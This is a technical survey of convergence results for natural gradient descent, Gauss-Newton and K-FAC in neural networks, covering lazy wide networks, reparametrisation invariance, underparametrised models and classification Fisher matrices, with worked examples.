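Bernacchia and colleagues explain why the off-diagonal blocks of the Fisher matrix can be discarded. In their generalised inverse, the block for layers i and j is 1/L² times the inverse of the matching Fisher block, transposed. For two weights a and b, the generalised inverse is ¼[[1/b², 1/(ab)], [1/(ab), 1/a²]]. Multiplying its first row by the gradient (eb, ea) gives e/(2b), with the diagonal and off-diagonal entries each contributing e/(4b). In a deeper network, all L blocks in a row likewise contribute identical terms. Inverting only the diagonal blocks therefore gives the right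 direction at L times the speed, which for two weights means e/b instead of e/(2b). Dividing the learning rate by L corrects this.

One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers wrote that the algorithm appears to be identical to K-FAC, which would make K-FAC exact for deep linear networks. A network of 16 layers with 20 units each has 6,400 weights, so its Fisher matrix has 41 million entries, while the algorithm needs only two 20 × 20 matrices per layer.

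### Tests and later work

Bernacchia and colleagues trained three linear networks to reproduce random networks of the same shape. Two had 16 layers, and the third had 12 layers that narrowed from 200 units to 2 and widened again. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from mini-batches, improved quickly and then slowed dramatically. The natural gradient method reduced the test error exponentially to its minimum within a few passes through the 10,000 training examples. The decay was exponential even though η = 1, batches of 1,000 and adaptive damping violated three of the four conditions.

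They also trained a non-linear network with eight layers to compress images of handwritten digits to 50 numbers and reconstruct them. The layer-by-layer rule only approximates the natural gradient for this network, but it still needed fewer training examples than SGD to reach a given error. Its advantage in computing time was modest because inverting the matrices for the 784-unit input layer is slow. This was a single small network, and the exponential theorem does not apply to it.

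Zhang and colleagues proved the first convergence rates for non-linear networks a year later. Karakida and Osawa (2020) then extended the argument about blocks in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*. Discarding the off-diagonal blocks amounts to treating each layer as a separate model with its own Jacobian J_l. If each J_l has full row rank, J_l J_l† is the identity, and the L layers together move the predictions straight towards their targets at L times the usual speed. Karakida and Osawa proved that this holds in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where J hardly changes during training. In a test on 100 digit images with layers 4,096 units wide, the measured training curves matched the theory.

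Keeping more of the Fisher matrix can make training diverge. When Karakida and Osawa also kept the blocks for neighbouring layers, a four-layer network trained as predicted, but a five-layer network diverged as they reduced the damping towards zero. The approximations also lead to different final weights and therefore different predictions on new inputs.

Bernacchia and Hennequin later co-wrote *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which takes a different approach to curvature. The method uses changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged, such as swapping two hidden units. The gradient at one setting of the weights determines the gradients at all equivalent settings, and the differences between these gradients give an estimate of the Hessian. For one choice of symmetries, the method reproduces the curvature estimates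 behind Shampoo and Muon, two optimisers for large networks.

### Relabelling the weights

The deep linear network and a single matrix W describe the same set of functions with different weights, and natural gradient flow moves the predictions identically in both. The same is true of any two models related by a smooth invertible change of weights θ = ζ(γ), where γ are the new weights. The new Jacobian is J times the invertible matrix of derivatives of ζ, so it has the same rank as J. If J has full row rank, df/dt = −e with either set of weights.

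van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, prove a version that doesn't need full row rank. The weights themselves can still take different paths. In their example the output is ξ₁ + ξ₂, and the alternative labelling replaces ξ₁ with 2θ₁. At ξ = (2, 1), the pseudo-inverse computed in the original weights gives the direction (3, 3). Computed in the new weights and translated back, it gives (4.8, 1.2). Both change the output by 6.

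Finite steps also break the invariance of the predictions, which is another way to understand the jump to 2,500. Along the line a = b, the model f = ab becomes f = w under the relabelling w = a². From w = 0.0001, one full step in w lands exactly on the target of 1, while a full step in a takes the prediction to 2,500. The relabelling is smooth and invertible only for w > 0, so if the target is −1, the flow in a stops at zero, while the flow in w continues past it.

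Martens bounds the discrepancy for a single step by the error in ζ's linear approximation over that step. This error is zero when ζ is linear, as in a change of units, and otherwise shrinks with the square of the step size. Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian, generally lacks this invariance even for infinitely small steps.

Following the flow more accurately restores some of the invariance. Song, Song and Ermon (2018), in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*, propose the midpoint method, which takes half a step, recomputes the direction there, and uses that direction for the whole step. From a = b = 0.5 with target 1 and η = 0.1, an ordinary natural gradient step moves the product to 0.3306 when taken in a and to 0.3250 when taken in w. The midpoint method gives 0.3205 and 0.3213, which shrinks the gap from 0.0056 to 0.0007. The method helps little near the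 singular point, where a full midpoint step from a = b = 0.01 still sends the product to about 156. It also needs two Fisher inversions per step, so Song and colleagues developed a correction that needs only one.

Invariance is a drawback when the choice of architecture carries useful information. In *Depth Without the Magic*, Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021) adapted the algorithm of Bernacchia and colleagues to other networks that multiply weights together. They trained a product of matrices to match one observed entry of an 11 × 11 matrix. With two or more layers, gradient descent also changed the unobserved entries, which is how it favours simple, low-rank matrices. Natural gradient descent changed only the observed entry, whatever the depth.

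The difference was larger in a classification task where only 20 of 1,000 input features mattered. With fewer examples than features, gradient descent on products of two or three weights per feature reached up to 90% test accuracy, because this parametrisation biases it towards solutions that use few features. Natural gradient descent did no better than chance.

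## Wide two-layer networks trained in finite steps

A full natural gradient step from a bad start threw the model f = ab far past its target, because the linear approximation behind the step leaves out the product of the two weight changes. This product matters less when many pairs of weights share the work. Take m pairs and one data point:

f = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_m b_m)/√m

Each weight starts at 1 or −1 at random. A sum of m random signs is typically about √m in size, so dividing by √m keeps the first prediction near 1 in size for any m. K, the sum of all the squared weights divided by m, starts at 2.

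Suppose the prediction starts at 1 and the target is −1. One natural gradient step with η = 1 changes every weight by 1/√m and leaves a residual of exactly 1/m. With a single pair of weights (m = 1), both weights become zero, so J vanishes and training stops. With 100 pairs, each weight changes by 0.1 and the residual falls from 2 to 0.01. With 10,000 pairs, each weight changes by 0.01 and the residual falls to 0.0001.

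### The lazy regime

With m pairs, the Jacobian's relative change in that one step is 1/√m, which is 10% for 100 pairs and 1% for 10,000. The prediction still changes by the full amount because many tiny weight changes add up.

Researchers call this the lazy regime: J hardly changes from its initial value during training, so the network behaves like a linear model in its weights. Its output can still be a complicated curve as a function of the input. A two-layer network enters this regime when it has many hidden units, starts from random weights and has the form

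f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r φ(w_r · x)

Here m is the width (the number of hidden units), w_r holds the input weights of unit r, a_r is its output weight, and φ is the activation function. The same thing happens in deep networks with smooth activations. Karakida and Osawa rely on a bound showing that J changes by at most a constant times the distance the weights have moved, divided by √m.

### A theorem for finite steps

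Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about natural gradient descent with steps of ordinary size. It covers any model with squared loss that meets two conditions. The first is that J has full row rank at the starting weights, so that the smallest eigenvalue λ of the initial K is positive. (This requires at least as many weights as data points. The paper's first remark has the inequality the wrong way round.)

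The second condition is that J stays nearly constant in a ball around the start. For some constant C below ½, J must differ from its initial value by at most (C/3)√λ at all weights within a distance of 3‖e(0)‖/√λ. The difference between two matrices means the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If both conditions hold and

η ≤ (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)²

then after k steps

‖e(k)‖² ≤ (1 − η)^k ‖e(0)‖²

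The first step of the proof is to bound J's smallest singular value. This value is √λ at initialization, and changing a matrix by some amount lowers its smallest singular value by at most that amount. So J's smallest singular value stays above ⅔√λ throughout the ball, and J keeps full row rank.

Next, consider one step. Its length is at most η‖e‖ divided by the smallest singular value of J, which is at most 1.5η‖e‖/√λ. During the step, J differs from its value at the start of the step by at most (2C/3)√λ, since both are within (C/3)√λ of the initial J. The linear approximation is therefore wrong by at most the product of these two numbers, ηC‖e‖:

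e(k+1) = (1 − η) e(k) + an error of length at most ηC‖e(k)‖

Squaring this gives

‖e(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − 2η + 2ηC + η²(1 + C)²) ‖e(k)‖²

The factor in brackets is at most 1 − η exactly when η is within the theorem's limit.

The last part shows that the weights never leave the ball. The residual shrinks at each step that starts inside the ball, and so does the bound on the step's length. These bounds add up to at most 3‖e(0)‖/√λ, the radius of the ball. The argument isn't circular because the decay at each step only requires that the step start inside the ball, not that it end there. Suppose some step is the first to end outside. Every step up to and including that one started inside, so the residual decayed throughout and the total length of the steps was at most the radius. The weights are therefore still inside the ball, which contradicts the assumption that the step ended outside.

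For the model with m pairs, the C in the second condition is 9/√m, so the theorem applies only if there are at least 325 pairs. With 10,000 pairs, C is 0.09 and the step-size limit is 0.69. With 100 pairs the theorem doesn't apply, but a full step still removes 99.5% of the error, so the condition is much stricter than necessary for this model.

The guaranteed rate is also conservative. In a linear model J is constant, so C = 0 and e(k+1) = (1 − η) e(k). The squared residual shrinks as (1 − η)^(2k), twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as the theorem guarantees. With η = 0.1, a linear model reduces the residual a hundredfold in 44 steps, while the theorem guarantees this only after 88. Zhang and colleagues accept half the rate so that their bound can absorb the error term. Adding the lengths of (1 − η) e(k) and the error term, instead of squaring, shows that each step multiplies the length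 of the residual by at most 1 − η + ηC, for any η up to 1. The step lengths still add up to less than the radius, and the rate approaches that of a linear model as C goes to zero.

Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to other losses whose curvature lies between two positive bounds. If the method uses the pseudo-inverse of JᵀJ, the predictions approximately follow gradient descent in function space, and the rate depends on the ratio of the two bounds but not on K. They expect that using the Fisher matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss, would remove the dependence on this ratio.

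### Two-layer ReLU networks

To show that real networks can meet the two conditions, Zhang and colleagues analyse the two-layer network above with the ReLU activation, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. They fix each output weight a_r at 1 or −1 and train only the w_r, which start as normal random numbers with standard deviation ν. All inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel.

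In this network, the row of J for input x_i contains a_r x_i/√m for every unit that is switched on (w_r · x_i > 0) and zeros for the others. J therefore changes only when some unit switches on or off for some input. In a wide network each w_r moves very little, so only units that started close to the threshold can switch. The resulting bound on the change of J falls as m^(−1/6), so cutting C tenfold requires a million times as many units. For smooth models the bound falls much faster, as 1/√m.

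As the width grows, the initial K approaches a fixed matrix. Its entry for inputs i and j is

(x_i · x_j)(π − α)/(2π)

where α is the angle between the two inputs. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, which is positive because no two inputs are parallel. A width of order n log(n/δ)/λ₀ is enough for J to have full row rank at the start, with probability at least 1 − δ. Keeping J stable in the ball takes far more units, a width of order

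n⁴/(ν²λ₀⁴δ³)

At this width, natural gradient descent converges at the rate (1 − η)^k with a constant step size, independent of n and λ₀. Comparable proofs for gradient descent required steps of order 1/n, and their rates also depended on λ₀. As the width goes to infinity, C goes to zero and the largest allowed step size rises to 1, so a single step fits all the training data. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error on new data that matches the one for gradient descent.

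Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of width with images of the digits 4 and 9 from MNIST. The networks had two hidden layers of either 100 or 6,000 ReLU units each and random starting weights, and the targets were noisy. They computed the natural gradient approximately with 100 iterations of the conjugate gradient method. They plotted how the outputs moved as the step size increased from 0 to 1, next to the effect of a gradient step taken directly in function space, which leads straight to the targets. They report a good match for the network with 6,000 units per layer. The plots show single steps from the starting point, not training runs, and the theorem doesn't cover networks with two hidden layers. Still, the plots suggest that networks become lazy at widths far below those in the theorem.

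### How wide is wide enough?

The required width depends on λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix. Zhang and colleagues bound λ₀ from below by n^β/2, with β between 0 and 0.5. This bound can't be right, because every diagonal entry of the matrix is ½, so its eigenvalues average ½ and the smallest can't exceed ½.

*A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a more plausible estimate of the smallest eigenvalue for networks with smooth activations. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, it lies between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the range for a thousand inputs in ten dimensions is about 0.05 to 0.2. More generally, the smallest eigenvalue is at most of the order of the distance between the two closest inputs, so it is very small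 when the dataset contains near-duplicates.

If we put these values into the ReLU theorem and ignore ν, δ and the constants, the theorem requires between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁷ hidden units for the thousand data points. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, n⁴ alone is 1.3 × 10¹⁹, so the network would be too large to build.

Some of this required width comes from the activation function and the method of proof. For smooth activations, *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective* shows that a lightly damped flow stays in its ball if the width is of order n²/λ₀², given inputs of length 1 and targets of ordinary size. In the same example, this is between 20 million and 500 million units, which is still impractical but at least ten million times fewer. These theorems give sufficient widths and don't show that narrower networks fail.

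### Quadratic convergence

Tianle Cai and colleagues arrived at the data-space form of the update in 2019, at the same time as Zhang and colleagues but independently. They called the method Gram-Gauss-Newton and proved that it converges quadratically, meaning that the next error is at most a constant times the square of the current one. Once the error is small, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. In the model with 100 pairs, two full steps take the residual from 2 to 0.01 and then to −0.00000025.

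The two papers make different assumptions, as Xu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, explain. Zhang and colleagues study ReLU networks and allow a range of step sizes, whereas Cai and colleagues study smooth activations and always use η = 1. For regression with a smooth activation and η = 1, Xu and colleagues prove that

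‖e(k+1)‖ ≤ c · n^(3/2)/√(mλ₀³) · ‖e(k)‖²

where c is a constant that does not depend on the data. The multiplier shrinks as the network widens, because a wider network is closer to linear, and for a linear model a single full step leaves no error at all.

Smoothness makes the error of the linear approximation shrink with the square of the step length. The steps are short when the network's outputs are near the targets, so the error shrinks faster than the residual.

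### K-FAC and the inputs

Zhang and colleagues proved that K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix layer by layer to reduce computation, also converges exponentially on the two-layer ReLU network, but at a rate that depends on the inputs.

Let X be the matrix with the inputs x_i as rows. In a very wide network K-FAC moves each prediction towards its own target, but at a speed proportional to

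h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i

Statisticians call this number the leverage of the input. It is close to 1 if few other inputs point in a similar direction, and small if many do. Suppose there are ten inputs in the plane, nine pointing in almost the same direction and the tenth perpendicular to them. The nine have leverages of about 1/9 and the tenth has a leverage of about 1, so K-FAC corrects the tenth prediction about nine times as fast as the others.

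The guaranteed rate therefore depends on the condition number of XᵀX, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, which is about 9 in this example. For gradient descent, the guaranteed rate depends on the condition number of K instead. The proof for K-FAC also requires a somewhat wider network than the proof for exact natural gradient descent.

Preprocessing can remove the dependence on the inputs. The Forster transform applies an invertible linear map to the inputs and rescales each one to length 1, with the map chosen so that XᵀX becomes a multiple of the identity. All leverages are then equal, and a larger step size makes up for their small size. A linear map alone doesn't change K-FAC's progress, so the improvement comes from the rescaling.

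The predictions' speeds differ less in deep networks. Karakida and Osawa found that when K-FAC trains all L layers of a very wide network with a single output, the speed of prediction i is proportional to L − 1 + h_i. Since h_i is between 0 and 1, the fastest prediction in a ten-layer network moves at most a ninth faster than the slowest.

### When an approximation is as fast as the exact method

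Karakida and Osawa identified a condition under which an approximation of the Fisher matrix converges as fast as the exact one. In the lazy regime, a step that uses an approximate Fisher matrix G changes the predictions by −(η/n) J G⁻¹Jᵀe. The update is isotropic in function space, meaning that it treats all directions alike, if

(1/n) J G⁻¹Jᵀ = αI

for some positive constant α. Each step then multiplies the entire residual by 1 − αη. Training converges if αη is between 0 and 2, and a learning rate of 1/α fits all the training data in one step.

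The condition only has to hold at the random starting weights, provided that G⁻¹Jᵀ changes slowly as the weights move. Karakida and Osawa's proof resembles Zhang and colleagues' proof, but it replaces full row rank with the isotropy condition and applies to networks of any depth in the limit of infinite width. The table lists the values of α they found for networks with L layers, M units per hidden layer and n training examples.

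| Approximation of the Fisher matrix | α | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact, with the pseudo-inverse) | 1 | None beyond the general assumptions |
| One block per layer | L | None beyond the general assumptions |
| Blocks for each layer and its neighbours | L/3, rounded up | Fails for 5, 8, 11, … layers |
| K-FAC | nL | Single output, linearly independent inputs |
| One block per hidden unit | γM(L − 1), where γ is ½ for ReLU | Single output, linearly independent inputs, gradients treated as independent of the forward weights |

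The method that keeps neighbouring blocks gives weight 1 to every pair of layers that are the same or adjacent, and 0 to all other pairs. The L × L matrix of these weights has no inverse when L is 5, 8, 11 and so on, so the method fails at those depths. This explains why Karakida and Osawa's five-layer network diverged.

The approximation with one block per unit keeps only one in M(L − 1) of the entries of the Fisher matrix and is still isotropic, but an approximation that keeps only the diagonal entries is not. Karakida and Osawa computed the condition number of (1/n) J G⁻¹Jᵀ in a three-layer ReLU network. It approached 1 for the layer and unit blocks as the network widened. For the diagonal approximation, it was lower than for gradient descent but stayed above 1 at all widths.

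Karakida and Osawa also derived the final model for each method. In the infinite-width limit, exact natural gradient descent reaches the same weights as gradient descent. With one block per layer, the final model is the average of L models, each with one layer trained on its own. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the test accuracies computed from the limiting formulas were comparable across the approximations, and none was consistently best.

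*TENGraD* (Soori, Can and colleagues, 2021) keeps the layer blocks exact but avoids inverting these large matrices directly. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input and the error signal from the layer above, so the inner product of two such gradients is the inner product of the two inputs times that of the two error signals. *TENGraD* uses this to build each layer's Gram matrix from two small matrices, each with one row and one column per example in the batch. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC has to invert two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which takes on the order of 2 billion operations. With a batch of 128 examples, *TENGraD* inverts one 128 × 128 matrix, which takes on the order of 2 million. Soori and colleagues prove linear convergence for deep ReLU networks, but the proof requires exact gradients and so does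 not cover mini-batches. In their image classification experiments, the method took less time than other approximate natural gradient methods and often less than SGD.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues extend the theorem to networks trained to satisfy a differential equation, where the loss contains derivatives of the network's output. The proof of Zhang and colleagues doesn't work here, because small weight changes can cause large changes in these derivatives. Xu and colleagues instead show that each hidden unit's weights stay close to their starting values. For step sizes below 1 they obtain the same rate, (1 − η)^k, and the required width hardly depends on the number of data points except through λ₀.

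In their experiments, which used a more realistic width of 128 hidden units, batches of 100 points and η = 0.1, the loss first fell at roughly the predicted rate and then slowed down. A fit over whole runs showed it falling as a power of the number of steps k, between k^(−1.1) and k^(−1.9) depending on the equation, rather than as 0.9^k. The runs broke two of the four conditions by using mini-batches and finite steps, and the network was far too narrow for the theorem to apply.

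Newton's method behaves the same way when the network is wide enough. In *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026) add a small multiple of the identity to the Hessian so that it stays positive definite. They prove that the changes to individual weights vanish as the width grows, so the network again becomes a linear model. The added term slows the decay of error components with small eigenvalues, as damping does. Without it, the infinitely wide network would fit the data in one step.

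*Geometric Convergence of Gauss–Newton for Neural Networks* (2026) proves exponential decay for damped Gauss-Newton training, in continuous time and in finite steps, at rates that don't depend on the smallest eigenvalue of K. The damping has to adapt to the curvature during training. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) bounds the error in deep networks with smooth activations after a finite number of damped steps that each use a mini-batch instead of all the data, and shows how the bound depends on batch size, width and depth.

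Almost all of these proofs describe lazy networks, whose hidden units respond to each input almost as they did at the start. Such networks learn to combine random features but don't learn new ones. Arbel and colleagues study one-hidden-layer networks under mean-field scaling, which divides the output by m instead of √m, so the hidden units have to move much further. They prove that continuous-time Gauss-Newton training still converges faster than gradient descent in this regime. In their experiments on a synthetic regression task, Gauss-Newton learned features that generalised well when the initial weights were small and a small step size slowed convergence.

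## Models with fewer weights than data points

The theorems for wide networks require at least as many weights as data points. When p < n, J has too few columns to have full row rank, so the first of the four conditions always fails. The flow can still converge to the best fit the model can achieve, but its speed depends on the targets.

### The reachable part of the residual

The chain rule still gives df/dt = −J J†e. When J lacks full row rank, J J† is an orthogonal projection P, which replaces a vector in function space with the closest change in the predictions that a small weight change can produce:

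df/dt = −P e

*Natural gradient descent with momentum* also describes the natural gradient step as a projection of the error onto the model's tangent space, which is the set of changes in the predictions that small weight changes can produce, to first order. The predictions follow a well-defined path even when several weights have the same effect and the weights therefore have no unique path. *Expansive Natural Neural Gradient Flows for Energy Minimization* (2025) treats the unprojected flow in an infinite-dimensional function space as an ideal that a model with finitely many weights cannot follow exactly, and projects it onto the tangent space.

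If the columns of J are linearly independent, JᵀJ has an ordinary inverse and P = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ. P has p eigenvalues equal to 1 and n − p equal to 0. For a model with 800 weights and 2,048 data points, P keeps on average 39% of the squared length of a residual pointing in a random direction.

The smallest example has one weight and two data points with the same prediction, f = (θ, θ), and targets y = (0, 2). Start at θ = 3, where the residual is (3, 1) and the loss is 5. P replaces both entries with their average, so P e = (2, 2), and the unreachable remainder is (1, −1). The flow is dθ/dt = −(θ − 1), which gives

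θ = 1 + 2 exp(−t), L = 1 + 4 exp(−2t)

The loss is 1.54 at t = 1 and 1.01 at t = 3. It never falls below 1, because the best single guess for the targets 0 and 2 is their average, which gives a loss of 1. In any model that is linear in its weights, P is constant, so the reachable part of the residual decays as exp(−t) and the rest doesn't change. The excess loss (the loss minus its floor) therefore decays as exp(−2t).

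On a logarithmic plot, the excess loss follows a straight line, but the loss flattens as it approaches its floor. Since the floor is usually unknown during training, a flattening curve could mean either that the method has slowed down or that the loss is already close to the lowest value the model can reach.

### A model that moves on a circle

The predictions a neural network can reach form a curved surface, so P changes as the weights move. For example, if the model again has one weight and two data points but f = (cos θ, sin θ), the predictions can move only around a circle of radius 1. If the target is (r, 0) with r > 0, the best fit is at θ = 0, where the loss is ½(1 − r)².

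JᵀJ is 1 everywhere on the circle and Jᵀe = r sin θ, so natural gradient flow is

dθ/dt = −r sin θ

The excess loss is r(1 − cos θ). Near the best fit, θ shrinks as exp(−rt) and the excess loss as exp(−2rt).

| Target r | Loss floor | Excess loss near the best fit | Step size must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.405 | exp(−0.2t) | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | exp(−t) | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | exp(−2t) | 2 |
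| 2 | 0.5 | exp(−4t) | 1 |

The flow matches the ideal rate only at r = 1, where the circle passes through the target and the fit is perfect. If the target lies inside the circle, the circle bends around it, so moving away from the best fit increases the distance to the target only slightly, and the force pulling the predictions back is weak. If the target lies outside, the circle bends away from it and the force is stronger. If the target is at the centre, every point on the circle fits equally well and the predictions don't move.

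The last column matters for finite steps. Near the best fit, each step multiplies θ by about 1 − ηr. With r = 3 and η = 1, θ goes from 0.1 to −0.20 and then to 0.40, so full steps move the model away from its best fit.

The flow also stops at θ = π, where the loss is highest, because the residual there is perpendicular to the circle and P e = 0. Unlike a model whose J has full row rank, this one can stop at its worst fit. Starting near θ = π causes a plateau even when a perfect fit exists. With r = 1 and a start 0.01 short of π, the flow takes 5.3 units of time to reach θ = π/2. Natural gradient flow avoided the plateau of f = ab by dividing by a small K, but here JᵀJ is 1 everywhere, so dividing by it changes nothing.

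### Residual times curvature

The same calculation works for any smooth model near its best fit. Write the Hessian of the loss as H = JᵀJ + S, where S is the residual-times-curvature term that Gauss-Newton drops. A small deviation d from the best weights then follows

dd/dt = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹H d = −(I + (JᵀJ)⁻¹S) d

If the model fits the data perfectly or is linear in its weights, S is zero and the error along every direction decays at rate 1. Otherwise the rates are 1 plus the eigenvalues of (JᵀJ)⁻¹S. For the circle, the rate is 1 + (r − 1) = r.

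Only the curvature of the set of reachable predictions matters here, not the choice of coordinates for the weights. Changing the coordinates adds only tangent vectors to the second derivatives of the predictions, and these have no effect at the best fit because the residual there is perpendicular to the tangent space.

Newton's method divides by H, which restores rate 1 near the best fit. On the circle, its flow is dθ/dt = −tan θ. If θ starts between π/2 and π, though, this flow moves towards π, the worst fit, whereas natural gradient flow moves towards 0.

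*Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a related result for variable projection, a method that solves for the output weights exactly and trains only the others. When the model has fewer weights than data points, a point where the gradient vanishes is a local minimum if the residual is small enough relative to the second derivatives of the hidden features. Otherwise it may be a saddle point, or a global maximum if the targets are perpendicular to everything the hidden features can express.

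### Cayci's theorem

Semih Cayci used this picture to prove a convergence theorem in *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks*. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation such as tanh, and only its input weights change during training. The flow uses the inverse of JᵀJ without damping.

The proof assumes that the columns of J are linearly independent at the start, with the smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ at least 4λ₀², so the smallest singular value of J is at least 2λ₀. Let L_J be a constant such that J changes by at most L_J times the distance the weights move. Within a distance λ₀/L_J of the starting weights, the smallest singular value of J then stays at least λ₀. In this ball, different weights give different predictions, and the reachable predictions form a smooth p-dimensional surface in function space. For a single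 tanh unit with two weights and three data points, this is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

P projects onto the plane that touches this surface at the current predictions, so natural gradient flow is steepest descent on the surface. The loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖P e‖²

This shows that the loss never rises, but not that it falls quickly, since P e can be tiny far from the best fit, for example near θ = π on the circle. Cayci therefore studies the loss along geodesics, which are the surface's equivalent of straight lines. Along a geodesic travelled at unit speed, the second derivative of the squared loss is 1 plus a correction for the bending of the surface. The correction is at most the length of the residual times a bound on the curvature.

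If that product is at most ½, the second derivative is at least ½ everywhere on the relevant part of the surface. It follows that the excess loss is at most ‖P e‖², so it falls at a rate of at least 1:

L(t) − L_min ≤ L(0) exp(−t)

This rate does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. The exponent is half the ideal one because the proof allows for the curvature cancelling half of the loss's own second derivative. This happens in the circle example at r = 0.5, where the residual at the best fit has length ½, the curvature is 1, and the excess loss decays as exp(−t).

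### The output scale and the start

To keep the correction small, Cayci multiplies the network's output by a constant α. This magnifies the surface, and a magnified surface is flatter, just as a circle of radius α has curvature 1/α. For squared loss the theorem requires

α ≥ 4 L_J‖y‖/λ₀²

Scaling also means that the weights need to move less to change the predictions by a given amount, which keeps them inside the ball.

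The predictions must start at zero, or α would magnify the initial error along with the surface. A common method is to pair each hidden unit with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign. This fails when there are fewer weights than data points, because the columns of J for each pair are the same up to sign, so JᵀJ has no inverse. Cayci instead subtracts the network's initial output as a fixed offset.

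The smallest eigenvalue no longer appears in the rate, but it still determines the required α. For example, a network of 100 tanh units with 8 inputs each has 800 weights. With 2,048 data points whose inputs have length 1 and whose targets are 1 or −1, L_J is about 3.5. If the smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ is 0.04, λ₀² is 0.01 and α must be about 63,000. The starting weight vector has length about 28 and the weights stay within 0.03 of it, so the network is deep in the lazy regime.

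In the theorem, "best" means best within this ball, not best among all settings of the weights. The proof also assumes that the best fit lies inside the ball, not on its edge. Cayci warns that a very large α confines training to a smaller region, where the best available fit is worse. Tests on a synthetic regression task and on California house prices, each with 2,048 examples, showed this effect. The scale α therefore has to be large enough to keep JᵀJ invertible but no larger than necessary.

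The proof has a gap. It requires the geodesics between low-loss points to stay in the low-loss part of the surface, and it cites a textbook result for this. But that result applies only to functions already known to be convex along geodesics, which is the claim to be proved in the next step.

*Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (Zheng, Wang and Yang, 2026) replaces this step with explicit conditions. It splits training into a series of smaller problems, each with a penalty on how far the predictions move. A strong penalty confines each problem to a small, nearly flat patch of the surface, so the proof doesn't need a large α. One condition is that weights outside a small ball cannot reproduce the current predictions. Read literally, this fails for any network with two interchangeable hidden units, because swapping them gives distant weights with identical predictions.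 The paper calls the condition plausible away from such symmetries.

### Finite steps

Cayci announces an extension to discrete time in the introduction, but the discrete-time theorem covers only damped training with more weights than data points. The abstract of the 2026 published version, *Geometric Convergence of Gauss–Newton for Neural Networks*, also states the discrete-time result only for that case.

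Zheng and colleagues prove a bound for discrete steps on each of their smaller problems. For squared loss, let ν be the second derivative of the penalised loss, which is 1 plus the strength of the penalty. If the step size η is at most 2/(3ν), each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − νη/2, so the largest allowed step removes at least a third of it.

The bound applies to steps that follow a geodesic. On the circle, these are the same as ordinary steps in θ, because θ measures distance along the circle. In a network, an ordinary Gauss-Newton step moves the weights along a straight line, and the predictions generally leave the geodesic. Zheng and colleagues note that no implementation computes geodesic steps. They regard their theorem as a companion to the practical method and do not prove a bound for that method.

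### Gradient descent with too few weights

The theory for first-order methods in this setting is weaker. According to Cayci, existing proofs for gradient descent under comparable assumptions give rates slower than exponential. They also cover only the average or the best of the weights visited, not the final ones, and they need early stopping or a projection to keep the weights near their initial values. Earlier work proved exponential rates for gradient flow, but with an unspecified dependence on the Gram matrix.

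These differences are between upper bounds, so they don't prove that gradient descent is slower on a given problem. On the circle, gradient flow and natural gradient flow are identical because JᵀJ is 1. The inverse evens out the eigenvalues of JᵀJ but doesn't reduce the slowdown caused by the residual and the curvature.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on nonlinear regression and a small image-generation model. On each of the smaller problems, their Gauss-Newton solver reached lower errors than first-order methods in far fewer iterations. Its advantage in the amount of computation needed was less clear and varied by problem.

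## Classification with three versions of the Fisher matrix

For squared loss the Fisher matrix is JᵀJ up to a constant, so natural gradient descent and Gauss-Newton are the same method. For a classifier the Fisher matrix and JᵀJ differ, and the empirical Fisher is a third matrix. Even when all four conditions hold, the training loss falls exponentially with the Fisher matrix, as 1/t with JᵀJ, and in a straight line with the empirical Fisher.

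### Softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with c classes returns c numbers for each input, known as logits and written z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_c))

In this section p stands for these probabilities, not for the number of weights. The label y is a one-hot vector, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy loss of an example is −log q, where q is the probability of the correct class. A ten-class model with equal logits has q = 0.1 and a loss of 2.30.

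The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is p − y, which replaces the residual. The prediction vector f now stacks the logits of all the examples, so J has nc rows. If we stack p and y in the same order, the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀ(p − y).

### One equation for three matrices

All three matrices have the form JᵀMJ, apart from a factor of 1/n that cancels as it did for squared loss. M consists of one c × c block per example:

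- For the true Fisher matrix, the block is H = diag(p) − p pᵀ.
- For the plain Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀJ, it is the identity.
- For the empirical Fisher, it is (p − y)(p − y)ᵀ.

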